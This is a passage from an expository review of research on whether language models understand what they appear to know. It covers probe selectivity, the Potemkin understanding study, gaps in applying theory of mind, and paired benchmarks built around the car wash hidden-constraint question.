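John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a more widely used check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model, to identify each word's part of speech. They also trained probes of the same kind on a control task, which randomly assigns each word one of the same 45 part-of-speech labels. "Dog" might always be a verb and "run" always a preposition. No language model has learned these labels, so a probe can only succeed by memorising the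 label for each word. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identify parts of speech about equally well. But the large network does almost as well with meaningless labels, so its 97.3% is poor evidence that ELMo represents parts of speech. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on the second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because the first layer makes individual words easier to identify.

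Critics have questioned the reasoning behind control tasks. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a new kind of probe that scored 74.48% on random labels, which would make it the least selective of those tested, although the paper's other evidence suggested otherwise. A probe may succeed on random labels partly because the labels depend on the word's identity, which the model's activations already contain in a form that is easy to use. Low selectivity is therefore best taken as a warning that the result is ambiguous, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' inner workings, treats it the same way.

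Selectivity also can't separate two real properties that always occur together. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect whether an animal can fly, using robins, eagles, dogs and horses. The flying animals in this set all have feathers, and the others don't. The probe may have learned to detect feathers, and the researcher couldn't tell from its score on these animals. The researcher would have to add bats, which fly without feathers, and penguins, which have feathers but don't fly. Similarly, a probe trained on true and false sentences may detect which words tend to occur together rather than whether a sentence is true. To find out, the researcher would have to include true sentences with unlikely combinations of words in the test.

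Even a selective probe for the right property shows only that the information is present. In the hardest COMPS items, a probe might correctly identify the wug as a robin from the activations, while the model gives the property to whichever creature was mentioned last. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers could replace the activations that identify the wug as a robin with ones from a text where the wug is a penguin, and check whether "can fly" becomes less probable. The swaps by Rodriguez and colleagues were a test of this kind.

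Interventions can also mislead, because the answer may stay the same if the model has a second copy of the information elsewhere, or change because the new activations altered more than the researcher intended. Probes and interventions can support each other. In an experiment from *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied activations from step-by-step solutions into runs where the model answered directly, and trained probes to predict which copies would work. Copies from early in a solution worked more often, so a probe could have succeeded just by detecting position. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. All 50 real probes in the main results did better than their controls.

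### Probing knowledge and reasoning

Wang and colleagues used internal measurements to compare benchmarks that mostly need facts with ones that mostly need reasoning. One measurement, the share of early-layer activations close to zero, differed considerably across 24 benchmarks. When the researchers added the word "Answer:" to the end of every question, the differences shrank, and the new ranking of the benchmarks had a correlation of only 0.37 with the old one. Because the measurement had depended heavily on how each question ended, they drew no conclusions about knowledge and reasoning from it alone.

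Their probes, which predicted the letter of the correct option just before the model answered, gave a clearer result. The researchers trained them at every layer of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on two knowledge benchmarks, BioMixQA (medicine) and SciQ (school science), and two reasoning benchmarks, LogiQA and MathQA. The baseline was the score from always choosing the most common correct letter.

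On the knowledge benchmarks, accuracy rose through the middle and later layers in all three models. On the reasoning benchmarks, the probes for Llama and OLMo never got far above the baselines of 0.28 for LogiQA and 0.24 for MathQA, with peaks between 0.29 and 0.34. Qwen was an exception:

| Benchmark | Main demand | Qwen's best gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SciQ | knowledge | 0.69 |
| BioMixQA | knowledge | 0.22 |
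| LogiQA | reasoning | 0.18 |
| MathQA | reasoning | 0.11 |

For Qwen, the contrast between knowledge and reasoning comes mostly from SciQ, since BioMixQA is only slightly ahead of LogiQA. SciQ is also very easy for Qwen, which answered 94.7% of the questions correctly with a standard prompt. On MathQA, it scored 38.6% with a standard prompt and 83.3% when told to reason step by step. If the model needs those steps to find the answer, a probe applied beforehand may have no answer to detect. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a low probe score does not mean the information needed for reasoning is absent.

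They also point out that the original comparison used different prompt templates for the two kinds of benchmark, so either the task or the template could have caused the difference. The knowledge template contained an instruction to answer with a letter. The reasoning template contained an instruction to put the thinking between two markers, but it then supplied the markers with nothing between them. When the researchers ran all four benchmarks with both templates, the average gap between knowledge and reasoning remained, so the template is unlikely to explain the whole gap, at least for these benchmarks. The wrong options could still contribute, because a wrong answer to a science question is often a different thing altogether, while a wrong answer to a math problem may look almost identical to the right one.

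Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so the probes can't show how the models reach their answers, but a test of the answers gives some indication. The researchers took questions from SciQ and MathQA, removed the correct option and made "none of the above" the right answer. Accuracy fell by a median of 34.6 percentage points. Adding "none of the above" as an extra wrong option lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. A model that had worked out the answer should have been able to choose "none of the above" when that answer was missing. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss for several models on MathQA, but a large drop remained on SciQ, where the probes had done best. The probes may have been partly detecting the model's recognition of a familiar option on SciQ.

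## Defining a concept and failing to use it: the Potemkin study

Teachers often check whether a student understands a concept by asking for a definition. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Weeks and colleagues, 2025) examines whether a good definition is equally good evidence of understanding when a language model writes it. In the paper's opening example, OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly explained that in an ABAB rhyme scheme the first and third lines rhyme, and so do the second and fourth. When it had to supply the last word of the third line in a poem whose first line ended in "out", it chose "soft". Asked a further question, it recognised that the two words do not rhyme.

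Mancoridis and colleagues argue that no person would give this combination of answers. They call the failure potemkin understanding, after Potemkin villages, which were façades made to look like real villages.

### Why a few questions are enough for people

In the paper's formal argument, a concept is a set of rules for sorting things, such as the rule that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. An interpretation of the concept is a function *f* that takes any relevant text, such as a poem, and returns 1 if the text is a valid use of the concept and 0 if it isn't. The correct interpretation is *t*. Nobody can compare a student's interpretation with *t* on every possible poem, but Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams still work because people misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. For example, someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables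 will get every haiku wrong in the same way.

Let *H* be the set of all interpretations that people hold. A keystone is a set of questions *S*, with none to spare, that a person can answer correctly only with the correct interpretation:

if *f* is in *H* and *f*(*x*) = *t*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *f* = *t*

In this invented example, suppose people hold only the first four interpretations. The entries show whether the poem counts as a haiku under each interpretation.

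| Interpretation | Poem 1: 5-7-5, rhymed | Poem 2: 5-8-5, rhymed | Poem 3: 5-7-5, unrhymed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | yes | no | yes |
| The middle line has eight syllables | no | yes | no |
| Any three-line poem | yes | yes | yes |
| 5-7-5, and it must rhyme | yes | no | no |
| A language model | no | no | yes |

Poems 2 and 3 form a keystone, because each of the three misunderstandings gets at least one of them wrong. The model gets both right but wrongly rejects Poem 1. It has potemkin understanding, which means its interpretation matches *t* on the keystone but not everywhere.

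Keystones are therefore valid tests of models if models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways people do. The paper states this condition as the set of possible model interpretations being equal to the set of possible human ones, but it would be enough for every model interpretation to be one a person could have. If the condition fails, an exam score still predicts scores on more questions of the same kind, but it is no longer good evidence about other tasks, such as writing a haiku.

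A person who believed that haikus must not rhyme would give the same answers as the model in this example. If anyone holds that belief, Poems 2 and 3 are not a keystone. To show that some questions form a keystone, researchers would need a fairly complete list of the ways people misunderstand the concept, and Mancoridis and colleagues do not compile one for any concept. They rely on the intuition that someone who can clearly define a haiku understands haikus. *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students memorise definitions they cannot apply.

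### Thirty-two concepts and three ways to use them

The researchers treated the definition of each concept as its keystone, then tested whether models could use the concept. They chose 12 literary techniques, such as haiku and analogy; 9 concepts from game theory; and 11 psychological biases, such as the sunk cost fallacy (continuing with something only because of what one has already spent on it). They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model defined every concept, and the researchers judged 94.2% of the 224 definitions correct.

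In the classification task, a model had to decide whether an example was an instance of the concept. Some of the literary examples came from poetry competitions held after the models' training data ended. Economics PhD students wrote the game theory examples. For the biases, the researchers took 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and had psychologists label each post for two biases.

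In the generation task, models wrote examples under constraints. A prompt might ask for an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and contains the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed or completed a text so that it became an instance of the concept or stopped being one, for example by filling a gap in a haiku.

The potemkin rate is the share of wrong answers on such a task, counting only concepts that the model defined correctly. Random guessing gets half of the classification questions right, so there the researchers doubled the share:

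potemkin rate for classification = 2 × (1 − accuracy)

A rate of 1 then means the model did no better than guessing. The overall rate was 0.55, so the models got 27.5% of the answers wrong and 72.5% right. If they guessed whenever they didn't know, as in the rough conversion used for EWoK, they knew 45% of the answers. Doubling is a reasonable correction for chance, but readers could easily think 0.55 means the models got more than half of the questions wrong. The conference proceedings also give the overall rate as 0.44, although their rates for the seven models average 0.55.

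The rates for generation and editing were both 0.40. Mancoridis and colleagues did not double these rates, so 40% of the answers were wrong. The LessWrong post criticizes doubling for inflating the results, but its table halves the figures for all three tasks, which makes the error rates for generation and editing look half as high as they were.

### What the models got wrong

The overall rates combine very different results. The table shows the average share of wrong answers across the seven models, with the doubling undone.

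| Domain | Classification | Generation | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

The models did worst at classifying psychological biases but best at generating examples of them. Psychologists found no mistakes in the texts about biases that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote or edited, yet it disagreed with the labels on the Reddit posts 31% of the time. This may be because recognising a bias in a rambling post is harder than writing a clear example, or because some of the labels are debatable. In one post, a man worries because his girlfriend is secretive and always turns her phone away from him. The psychologists had to decide whether he showed naive cynicism, the assumption that other people act mainly from selfish motives. Three of them labelled each case and the majority decided, so a model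 could be marked wrong even when it agreed with one of the experts.

DeepSeek-R1 shows the contrast most clearly. It got 41% of the classifications about biases wrong, but only 9% of those about game theory, where the answer follows from the numbers.

A computer program checked the generated game theory examples, so their labels are reliable. But the tasks required more than understanding the concept. One task was to construct a game in which each of two players has three options, every payoff is a different number, and a specified number of outcomes are Pareto optimal, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Someone who understood Pareto optimality perfectly might still need several attempts on paper. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2-VL failed every game theory generation task.

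Game theory also accounts for 630 of the 791 edits, so the overall editing result of 0.40 mainly reflects edits to payoff tables, with little contribution from poems.

### The missing human baseline

Mancoridis and colleagues did not measure how well people do on these tasks. They argue that the tasks are not too hard, citing mistakes that people who understood the concept would not make. GPT-4o correctly stated that any two sides of a triangle must together be longer than the third, but then failed to name a possible length for the third side of a triangle with sides of 7 and 2, where any number between 5 and 9 would do. This is a strange mistake, but the researchers selected their examples to illustrate such mistakes, and the rule about triangles isn't among the 32 concepts. The examples show that strange failures happen, but not how much of the 27.5% or the 40% they make up.

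The missing baseline weakens the main argument as well as the comparison of scores. If people who can define Pareto optimality also fail some of the tasks, a definition is not a keystone even for people. A model that fails the same tasks may then misunderstand the concept in an ordinary human way, or may not misunderstand it at all. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same people to define each concept and then use it. The writer of the LessWrong post guesses that people would fail less often than the models did, which seems likely, but nobody has measured it here. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gives some reason for caution. It found that people and models failed in similar ways on problems about everyday causes and effects when one word was changed so that the right answer changed, and that people's accuracy was relatively low.

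The researchers anticipated a related objection, that one definition is too small a keystone. We might not trust a student who can state the quadratic formula until the student has applied it a few times. They therefore ran a simulation in which a model had to define the concept and also answer *k* classification questions correctly. They counted the model as understanding the concept only if it then answered ten more questions correctly. The model met this standard in 19% of cases when *k* was zero and in 40% when *k* was four.

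Mancoridis and colleagues call this improvement modest, and it shows that a definition and four correct answers are still weak evidence of a perfect record. But requiring ten correct answers is strict. A model with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly will get all ten right only 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). The increase from 19% to 40% corresponds to accuracy per question rising from about 85% to 91%. A model with 91% accuracy would fail the paper's criterion about 60% of the time, although it rarely misapplies the concept.

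### Models that contradict themselves

A model could fail to use a concept because it has a mistaken but stable idea of it, like the person who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables, or because it has no stable idea of it. To distinguish these possibilities, the researchers had nine models write five true and five false examples of each concept. In a separate conversation, each model then judged whether its own examples fit the concept. The incoherence score is twice the share of examples for which the model's judgment did not match the type it had been asked to write.

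| Model | Incoherence score | Share of mismatches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.64 | 32% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.61 | 30.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.04 | 2% |
| o3-mini | 0.03 | 1.5% |
| All nine models | 0.22 | 11% |

Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, hardly ever contradicted themselves. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that failures to use a concept reflect incoherence as well as mistaken ideas, which is plausible for some models. But incoherence can't explain most of the differences between models in how well they used the concepts. R1 was almost perfectly coherent and still got 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks wrong, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the least coherent models and had the lowest failure rates on both tasks.

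A mismatch can also be a sign of good judgment. If a model tries to write a slant rhyme (a near rhyme), produces two words that don't rhyme at all, and then correctly rejects them, the test counts the mismatch against it. The same happened in the ABAB example, where GPT-4o noticed that its rhyme had failed. It evidently knew what a rhyme was but failed to produce one.

The incoherence results are also hard to reconcile with the formal argument, which treats a model as having one interpretation that gives each text a fixed verdict. A model that accepts an example in one conversation and rejects it in another has no such interpretation. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this is normal for language models. Drawing on research into models' inner workings, they describe a model's output as the joint product of many parallel mechanisms, some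 more reliable than others. A person who explains something well can usually also predict it and diagnose problems with it, so one ability is good evidence of the others. In a model, each ability may depend on different mechanisms, so a good definition is weak evidence that the model can use the concept. Failing to use the concept is also weak evidence that the model has no sound grasp of it, because other mechanisms may have overridden the ones that worked.

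### Is the automatic figure a lower bound?

The benchmark needed many human labels, so Mancoridis and colleagues also devised a procedure that needs almost none. A model answers a question from MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions. If it answers correctly, it writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers. To catch models that approve everything, the researchers also had each model insert a subtle error into its answers and grade the altered answers. Any grade other than the expected one counts as a potemkin. Overall, 31% of the grades were unexpected, which is again doubled to give a potemkin rate of 0.62.

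In the paper's illustration, the model answers that two people are third cousins if a grandfather of one person's father and a grandfather of the other person's mother were brothers. It then grades this answer as wrong, although it is correct. The brothers' children are first cousins, their grandchildren are second cousins, and their great-grandchildren, the two people in the question, are third cousins.

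Mancoridis and colleagues call the result a lower bound on the true rate. They reason that a model that rejects its own answer misunderstood the concept either when answering, if the answer was wrong, or when grading, if the answer was right. The test misses misunderstandings when the model accepts its own wrong answer, so the true rate can only be higher.

This reasoning assumes that every unexpected grade comes from misunderstanding the concept, but a model may also make an arithmetic error and catch it when grading, or write an ambiguous question and read it differently the second time. The grading prompt also told the model to accept an answer only if all of its reasoning was completely correct, so a minor flaw in the explanation could lead the model to reject a right answer. And if a "subtle error" left the answer correct, a model that rightly approved it would be marked down.

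Let *c* be the share of answers with misunderstandings that the procedure detects, *m* the share with misunderstandings that it misses, and *s* the share with unexpected grades for other reasons. Then:

measured rate = *c* + *s*

true rate = *c* + *m*

The measured rate is a lower bound only if *s* is no greater than *m*. Suppose that of the 31 unexpected grades in every 100, 16 come from misunderstandings and 15 from slips and unclear questions (*s*), and that the procedure misses another 5 misunderstandings (*m*). The true rate would then be 21%, below the measured 31%. These numbers are invented, but the paper has no measurement of *s* or *m* that would rule them out. The measured rate is better described as a rate of disagreement with the expected grades.

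Comparing models by this figure is also risky, because each model is tested on questions and errors it generates itself. A model that writes harder questions or hides errors more skilfully will have more trouble grading the answers. A model that approves answers too readily also does badly, since approving everything, including all the spoiled answers, gives a rate of 1 even if the model has solved every problem. These effects might explain a result that the LessWrong post describes as puzzling. The reasoning models were far more coherent than the others but did no better on the automatic test, where the rate was 0.66 for o3-mini and only 0.46 for GPT-4o.

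### Newer models and related tests

*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026), which has the same first author as the Potemkin study, is the closest thing to a replication on newer models. It had ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, produce texts and then judge them in twelve tests. It did not repeat the test of definition against use, but two of its tests are close to the earlier incoherence test. In these, a model writes an unusual example or a non-example of a concept and then judges it. The scale is the reverse of the earlier one, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The models averaged 0.89 on examples and 0.67 on non-examples, which correspond to mismatches in 5.5% and 16.5% of cases.

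Together these average 11%, the same as in 2025. The new study used different concepts and asked for examples that were not in textbooks, so the matching averages don't rule out progress. Opus 4.5 averaged about 0.83 on the two tests, while the 2025 result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be 0.39 on this scale. The higher scores on valid examples may partly reflect a tendency to answer yes, which the researchers could not fully separate from consistency.

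A consistent model can also be wrong. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared the scores with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The more consistent models repeated more of them, even after the researchers adjusted for each model's accuracy on medical exam questions. This is thin evidence that consistency is harmful, because the comparison included only ten models and one of the twelve tests accounted for much of the association. Within a single model, consistency on a concept did not predict mistakes about it. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat a low incoherence score like o3-mini's as proof of understanding.

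Other researchers have found gaps between definition and use in technical subjects. In *CORE* (2025), when a model got a mathematics exercise wrong, the researchers asked it to describe the concept involved, and in most cases it did so correctly. GPT-4o, for example, could state the rational root theorem after failing to apply it. Because this check covers only failed exercises, it doesn't show how often a model that can state a theorem fails to apply it. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) found that models recognised when a term was in the wrong context but did not reliably judge definitions and rejected some correct ones, so a model that can write a good definition may still judge definitions poorly.

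A model may also define Pareto optimality correctly but lack another fact or technique that an exercise requires. *KLEAR* (2026) gave models the knowledge each question required, and more errors remained on the questions that demanded the most application of that knowledge.

### Knowing what someone believes and predicting what they will do

In *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (October 2026), Saxena, Janzen and Maaß found a similar gap in theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others and to reason about how these affect behavior. They distinguish explicit theory of mind, recognizing what someone believes, from applied theory of mind, using that belief to predict or evaluate what the person does. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed carton of milk that has gone sour. Asking whether the shopper knows that the milk is sour tests explicit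 theory of mind, while asking whether the shopper will pay for it or complain tests applied theory of mind.

The researchers used SimpleToM, a test that asks about the character's mental state, the character's likely behavior and whether that behavior is reasonable, all for the same story. The results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, were:

| Question | Correct |
|---|---|
| Mental state | 99.4% |
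| Behavior | 28.9% |
| Judgment of the behavior | 26.2% |
| All three | 51.5% |

The model almost always recognized the mental state but then usually chose the wrong behavior, perhaps because it tended to predict what a person who knew all the facts would do. The overall score alone looks like guessing, because each question has two possible answers and chance is 50%.

This comparison avoids some of the problems of the Potemkin study, because the questions concern the same short story and have the same number of options. Saxena and colleagues also tested whether the model lacked the ability to apply beliefs or had it but failed to use it. When they reminded the model of the character's mental state, accuracy on behavior rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. The model could already identify that mental state in nearly every story. Much of the original failure therefore came from not applying a belief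 the model could identify. Even so, 63.2% is not far above chance. Combining the reminder with brief extra training on a related question and its answer raised accuracy to 69.7%.

When the researchers instead put the answered question in the prompt as an example, Llama's accuracy on behavior questions rose to 66.0%, but its accuracy on judgment questions fell from 26.2% to 14.0%.

Across the three models in the study, which had 7 to 20 billion parameters, explicit accuracy exceeded applied accuracy by 21 to 72 percentage points on SimpleToM, but the gap was much smaller on other tests. On OpenToM, which uses stories with several characters, it ranged from 8.5 points to slightly below zero. On DynToM, which covers beliefs that change over time, Qwen-2.5-7B did 7.3 points better on the applied questions than on the explicit ones. The explicit and applied questions in these two tests are less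 closely matched than in SimpleToM, so differences in question difficulty may account for part of these results.

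## Walk or drive to the car wash: right answers for the wrong reason

In February 2026, a Mastodon user told four chatbots that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 meters away, then asked whether he should walk or drive. All four recommended walking. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that his post drew 943 comments on Hacker News.

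The question contains a hidden constraint, an unstated requirement that any workable answer has to meet. It is a good test of whether a model applies what it knows, because the fact it depends on is so ordinary. Jo asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question 20 times, with the distance changed to 100 meters, and never got the right answer. When Jo then asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked, the model corrected itself in 95% of cases. The second question is a strong hint, but a model could hardly have used it without knowing that a car has to be present to be washed. Like the model that knew what the shopper believed but mispredicted what the shopper would do, Sonnet knew the fact and did not apply it.

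### Fifty-three models and 10,000 people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich put the original question to 53 models through Opper, a company whose service gives access to many models. Each model had to choose between walking and driving and give a reason. On the first run, 42 chose walking. Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times. Five models chose driving every time, 33 never did, and the other 15 varied. In a later poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of the 49 models that voted still chose walking.

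Rapidata, a company that collects human judgments, gave 10,000 people the same choice, and 71.5% chose driving. The rest presumably got it wrong because they answered quickly, not because they were unsure what a car wash does. People make this mistake too, although most of the models made it far more often.

Some of the right answers came with bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving on the first run on the grounds that producing food to replace the calories burned by walking pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In the ten later runs it repeated this argument but chose walking every time. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and fairly old model, chose driving in all ten runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in four. The small model may have understood the question better, or it may favor driving whatever the question. Wunderlich did not ask about any trip for which walking would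 be right, so the results can't show which explanation is correct.

*BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) widened the test to 100 brainteasers in 20 categories. In the category closest to the car wash question, one question is whether to walk or sail to a dock 100 meters along the shore to get a boat repaired. Eight Claude and GPT models averaged 40% in that category. Across all the questions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking (which lets it reason before answering), scored 80.3%, and GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Opus got 74% of the questions right on every run. The paper reports ten runs per question but only 300 responses per model, which would mean three runs, and the percentages fit three. Ten runs would probably have exposed more inconsistency.

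The 40% is a rough figure because each category had five questions. Tang also had no human baseline, and some of the expected answers are debatable. In one question, someone whose internet is down is supposed to call the provider instead of googling for help, but many people would google on their phone. Every model got the same three questions wrong on every run. Without human answers, it is impossible to tell whether those three are hard or the answer key is wrong.

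### Adding a question where walking is right

A model that answers "drive" may have worked out that the car has to be there, or it may just tend to answer "drive" whatever the errand. If its training text includes the discussions of early 2026, it may also have learned the answer to this particular question. A second question can help separate these possibilities. Suppose the person needs to pick up a gift card from the counter at the car wash. The car no longer needs to be there, so walking is the sensible choice for a short trip. A model that reasons about the constraint should switch to "walk", while one that tends to answer "drive" regardless will not. The two halves of an EWoK item expose a fixed preference in the same way.

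The researchers who built two tests on this principle, HOB and CORE-100, score it as follows. The cautious option is the one that satisfies the constraint, such as driving. Let pA be the share of answers that choose it when the constraint is active, and pR the share that choose it when the constraint has been removed. Then:

selectivity: S = pA − pR

balanced accuracy = (pA + (1 − pR)) / 2 = (1 + S) / 2

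The usual score is pA alone. The last row of this table shows a real result from CORE-100, and the others are imaginary models.

| Model | pA (usual score) | pR | S | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reasons about the constraint | 100% | 0% | 1 | 100% |
| Always picks the cautious option | 100% | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Always picks the other option | 0% | 0% | 0 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 | 90.8% |

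The first model, the second model and Opus 4.6 all look the same on the usual score. Paired scoring shows that Opus mostly changes its answer when it should, but sometimes over-applies the constraint. It chose the cautious option in 18.4% of its answers to questions where the constraint no longer applied.

### Changing only the distance

Before building the pairs, the researchers looked at how seven open-weight models with 4 to 120 billion parameters weigh distance against the need for the car. They compared the probabilities of the two answers:

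s = log p("walk") − log p("drive")

A positive score means the model favors walking. The researchers varied the distance from 10 meters to 100 kilometers for trips to the car wash and trips to get coffee. The score for coffee should fall with distance, since few people would walk 10 kilometers for a cup. The score for the car wash should be negative at every distance.

In practice, the two curves had much the same shape in every model, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.97, and the car-wash curve was lower. The purpose of the trip worked as one more argument for driving, which a short distance could outweigh. Four of the seven models illustrate this:

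| Model | s for coffee at 10 m | s for the car wash at 10 m | Average difference over all distances | First distance at which it favors driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

GPT-OSS-120B was the only one of the seven models to favor driving at the test question's distance of 100 meters, and it did so in all six wordings. It passed because it barely favored walking even when the trip was for coffee. The purpose of the trip shifted its score by about as much as it shifted that of GPT-OSS-20B, which failed every wording, yet an ordinary test would have credited only the larger model with understanding. Qwen3-4B still recommended walking when the trip was to the car wash, even though that purpose raised its odds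 of driving more than 20,000-fold on average, because it so strongly preferred walking short distances.

GPT-OSS-120B's success also depended on how its answer was measured. In Wunderlich's test, which asked for a choice and a reason, it chose driving in one run out of ten. The probabilities, by contrast, were measured before it wrote any reasoning.

A model can have curves of the same shape and still answer correctly. In a similar test, the researchers varied the price at a cheaper shop that didn't offer the needed service. The curves with and without this obstacle were again correlated, but five of six models chose correctly at every price because the obstacle always outweighed the saving. The car wash question is harder for these models because the constraint has less influence relative to the distance.

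### HOB: 500 questions

HOB has 500 prompts. They include 142 questions with an active constraint, 141 rewrites without it, and variants that make the misleading detail stronger or the constraint more explicit. Fourteen models answered each prompt ten times, and one of them, Qwen3-32B, also graded the answers. The models' average accuracy on the active questions depended heavily on the kind of constraint:

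| Constraint | Example | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% |
| Capability | Nobody can carry a sofa home on foot | 91.0% |
| Validity | A car with a flat tire isn't fit to drive | 93.3% |
| Scope | A gas station may not repair tires | 83.9% |
| Procedure | The store is closed | 81.7% |

Models may have scored low on presence because a sofa or a flat tire suggests difficulty, while a car wash doesn't sound hard to reach on foot. In 19 scenarios written with three strengths of misleading cue, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue, such as a car wash "literally 50 meters" from the front door, to 84.3% with a weak one, such as a distance of two miles.

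The models did worse without the constraint (73.9%) than with it (84.2%), which suggests that they apply it even when it is absent. However, the HOB rewrites are poor controls because they change more than the constraint. In the car wash question, someone needs a clean car for a road trip tomorrow, while in the rewrite they want a gift card for a friend's birthday. A model might respond to the road trip or the birthday rather than to whether the car is needed.

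When the researchers audited 100 of these pairs, the two versions differed in length by ten words on average. Only four pairs were close enough to count as minimal pairs under the standard they later set for CORE-100, which requires a difference of at most two words and a similarity of at least 0.80, where identical texts score 1.

### CORE-100: a hundred validated pairs

The researchers rebuilt the scenarios for CORE-100 (unrelated to the mathematics test CORE) so that the two versions of each differ in only one fact and the person's goal stays the same. In an invented example, a person wants a car washed and says either that it is parked at home or that it is already at the car wash.

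Twenty trained people rated the questions, with five rating each version. Within a round, nobody saw two versions of the same scenario. A pair of versions entered the test only if at least four of the five raters agreed on the best action in each and that action differed between the two. Two other people compared the versions side by side and both had to agree that only the intended fact had changed. In the first round, 54 of 100 scenarios passed. After rewriting many of the rest, the researchers accepted 28 in a second round and 18 in a third. They dropped questions with a debatable constraint, such as one that assumed a jewelry store wouldn't replace a watch battery.

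Ten models answered every question seven times in July 2026.

| | Correct, constraint active | Correct, constraint removed | S | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 88.3% | 0.88 | 93.8% |
| *Human raters* | 96.5% | 90.2% | 0.87 | 93.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 87.9% | 0.84 | 92.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 83.3% | 0.83 | 91.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 81.6% | 0.82 | 90.8% |
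| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 80.8% | 0.80 | 89.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 77.4% | 0.71 | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 75.1% | 0.65 | 82.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 76.3% | 0.64 | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 69.4% | 0.61 | 80.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 60.6% | 0.41 | 70.5% |

All ten models scored 4 to 11 points lower once the researchers paired the questions, and the ranking changed. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fourth, and DeepSeek R1 rose from fifth to second. GPT-5.4 lost the most. In 29 of the 100 pairs, it most often chose the cautious option in both versions, and in another eight it most often chose the other option in both. Its 91.6% score on the active questions therefore includes many answers that did not depend on the constraint.

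Only DeepSeek V4 Pro had a higher selectivity than the human raters, who scored 0.87. The raters' score is optimistic because the same ratings were used to select the items. An item was kept only if at least 80% of raters chose the cautious option in the active version and at most 20% chose it in the removed version, so their selectivity could not have been below 0.6. New people answering the same questions would probably score somewhat lower, and more models might then match them.

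Selectivity weights both kinds of error equally, which makes sense in a test of reasoning but less so in a test of advice. Driving to pick up a gift card only wastes a little fuel, whereas someone who walks to the car wash can't get the car washed.

Presence was again the hardest constraint. Across all models, accuracy on the active questions was 73% for presence and between 92% and nearly 100% for the other constraints. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious option in only 47% of its answers on presence, but in 100% of its answers on every other constraint. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on a car, the models chose driving 46% of the time on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes on active presence questions. Over-application was similar for every constraint, and the models chose the cautious option in 19% to 28% of their answers when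 the constraint no longer applied.

The researchers also added a clause stating the requirement and compared its effect with that of an irrelevant clause of similar length and form. The relevant clause raised accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and by 11 or 12 for Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. The irrelevant clause had almost no effect. These models could use the requirement when given it, so many of their errors came from failing to supply it themselves.

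### Prompts that seem to fix the problem

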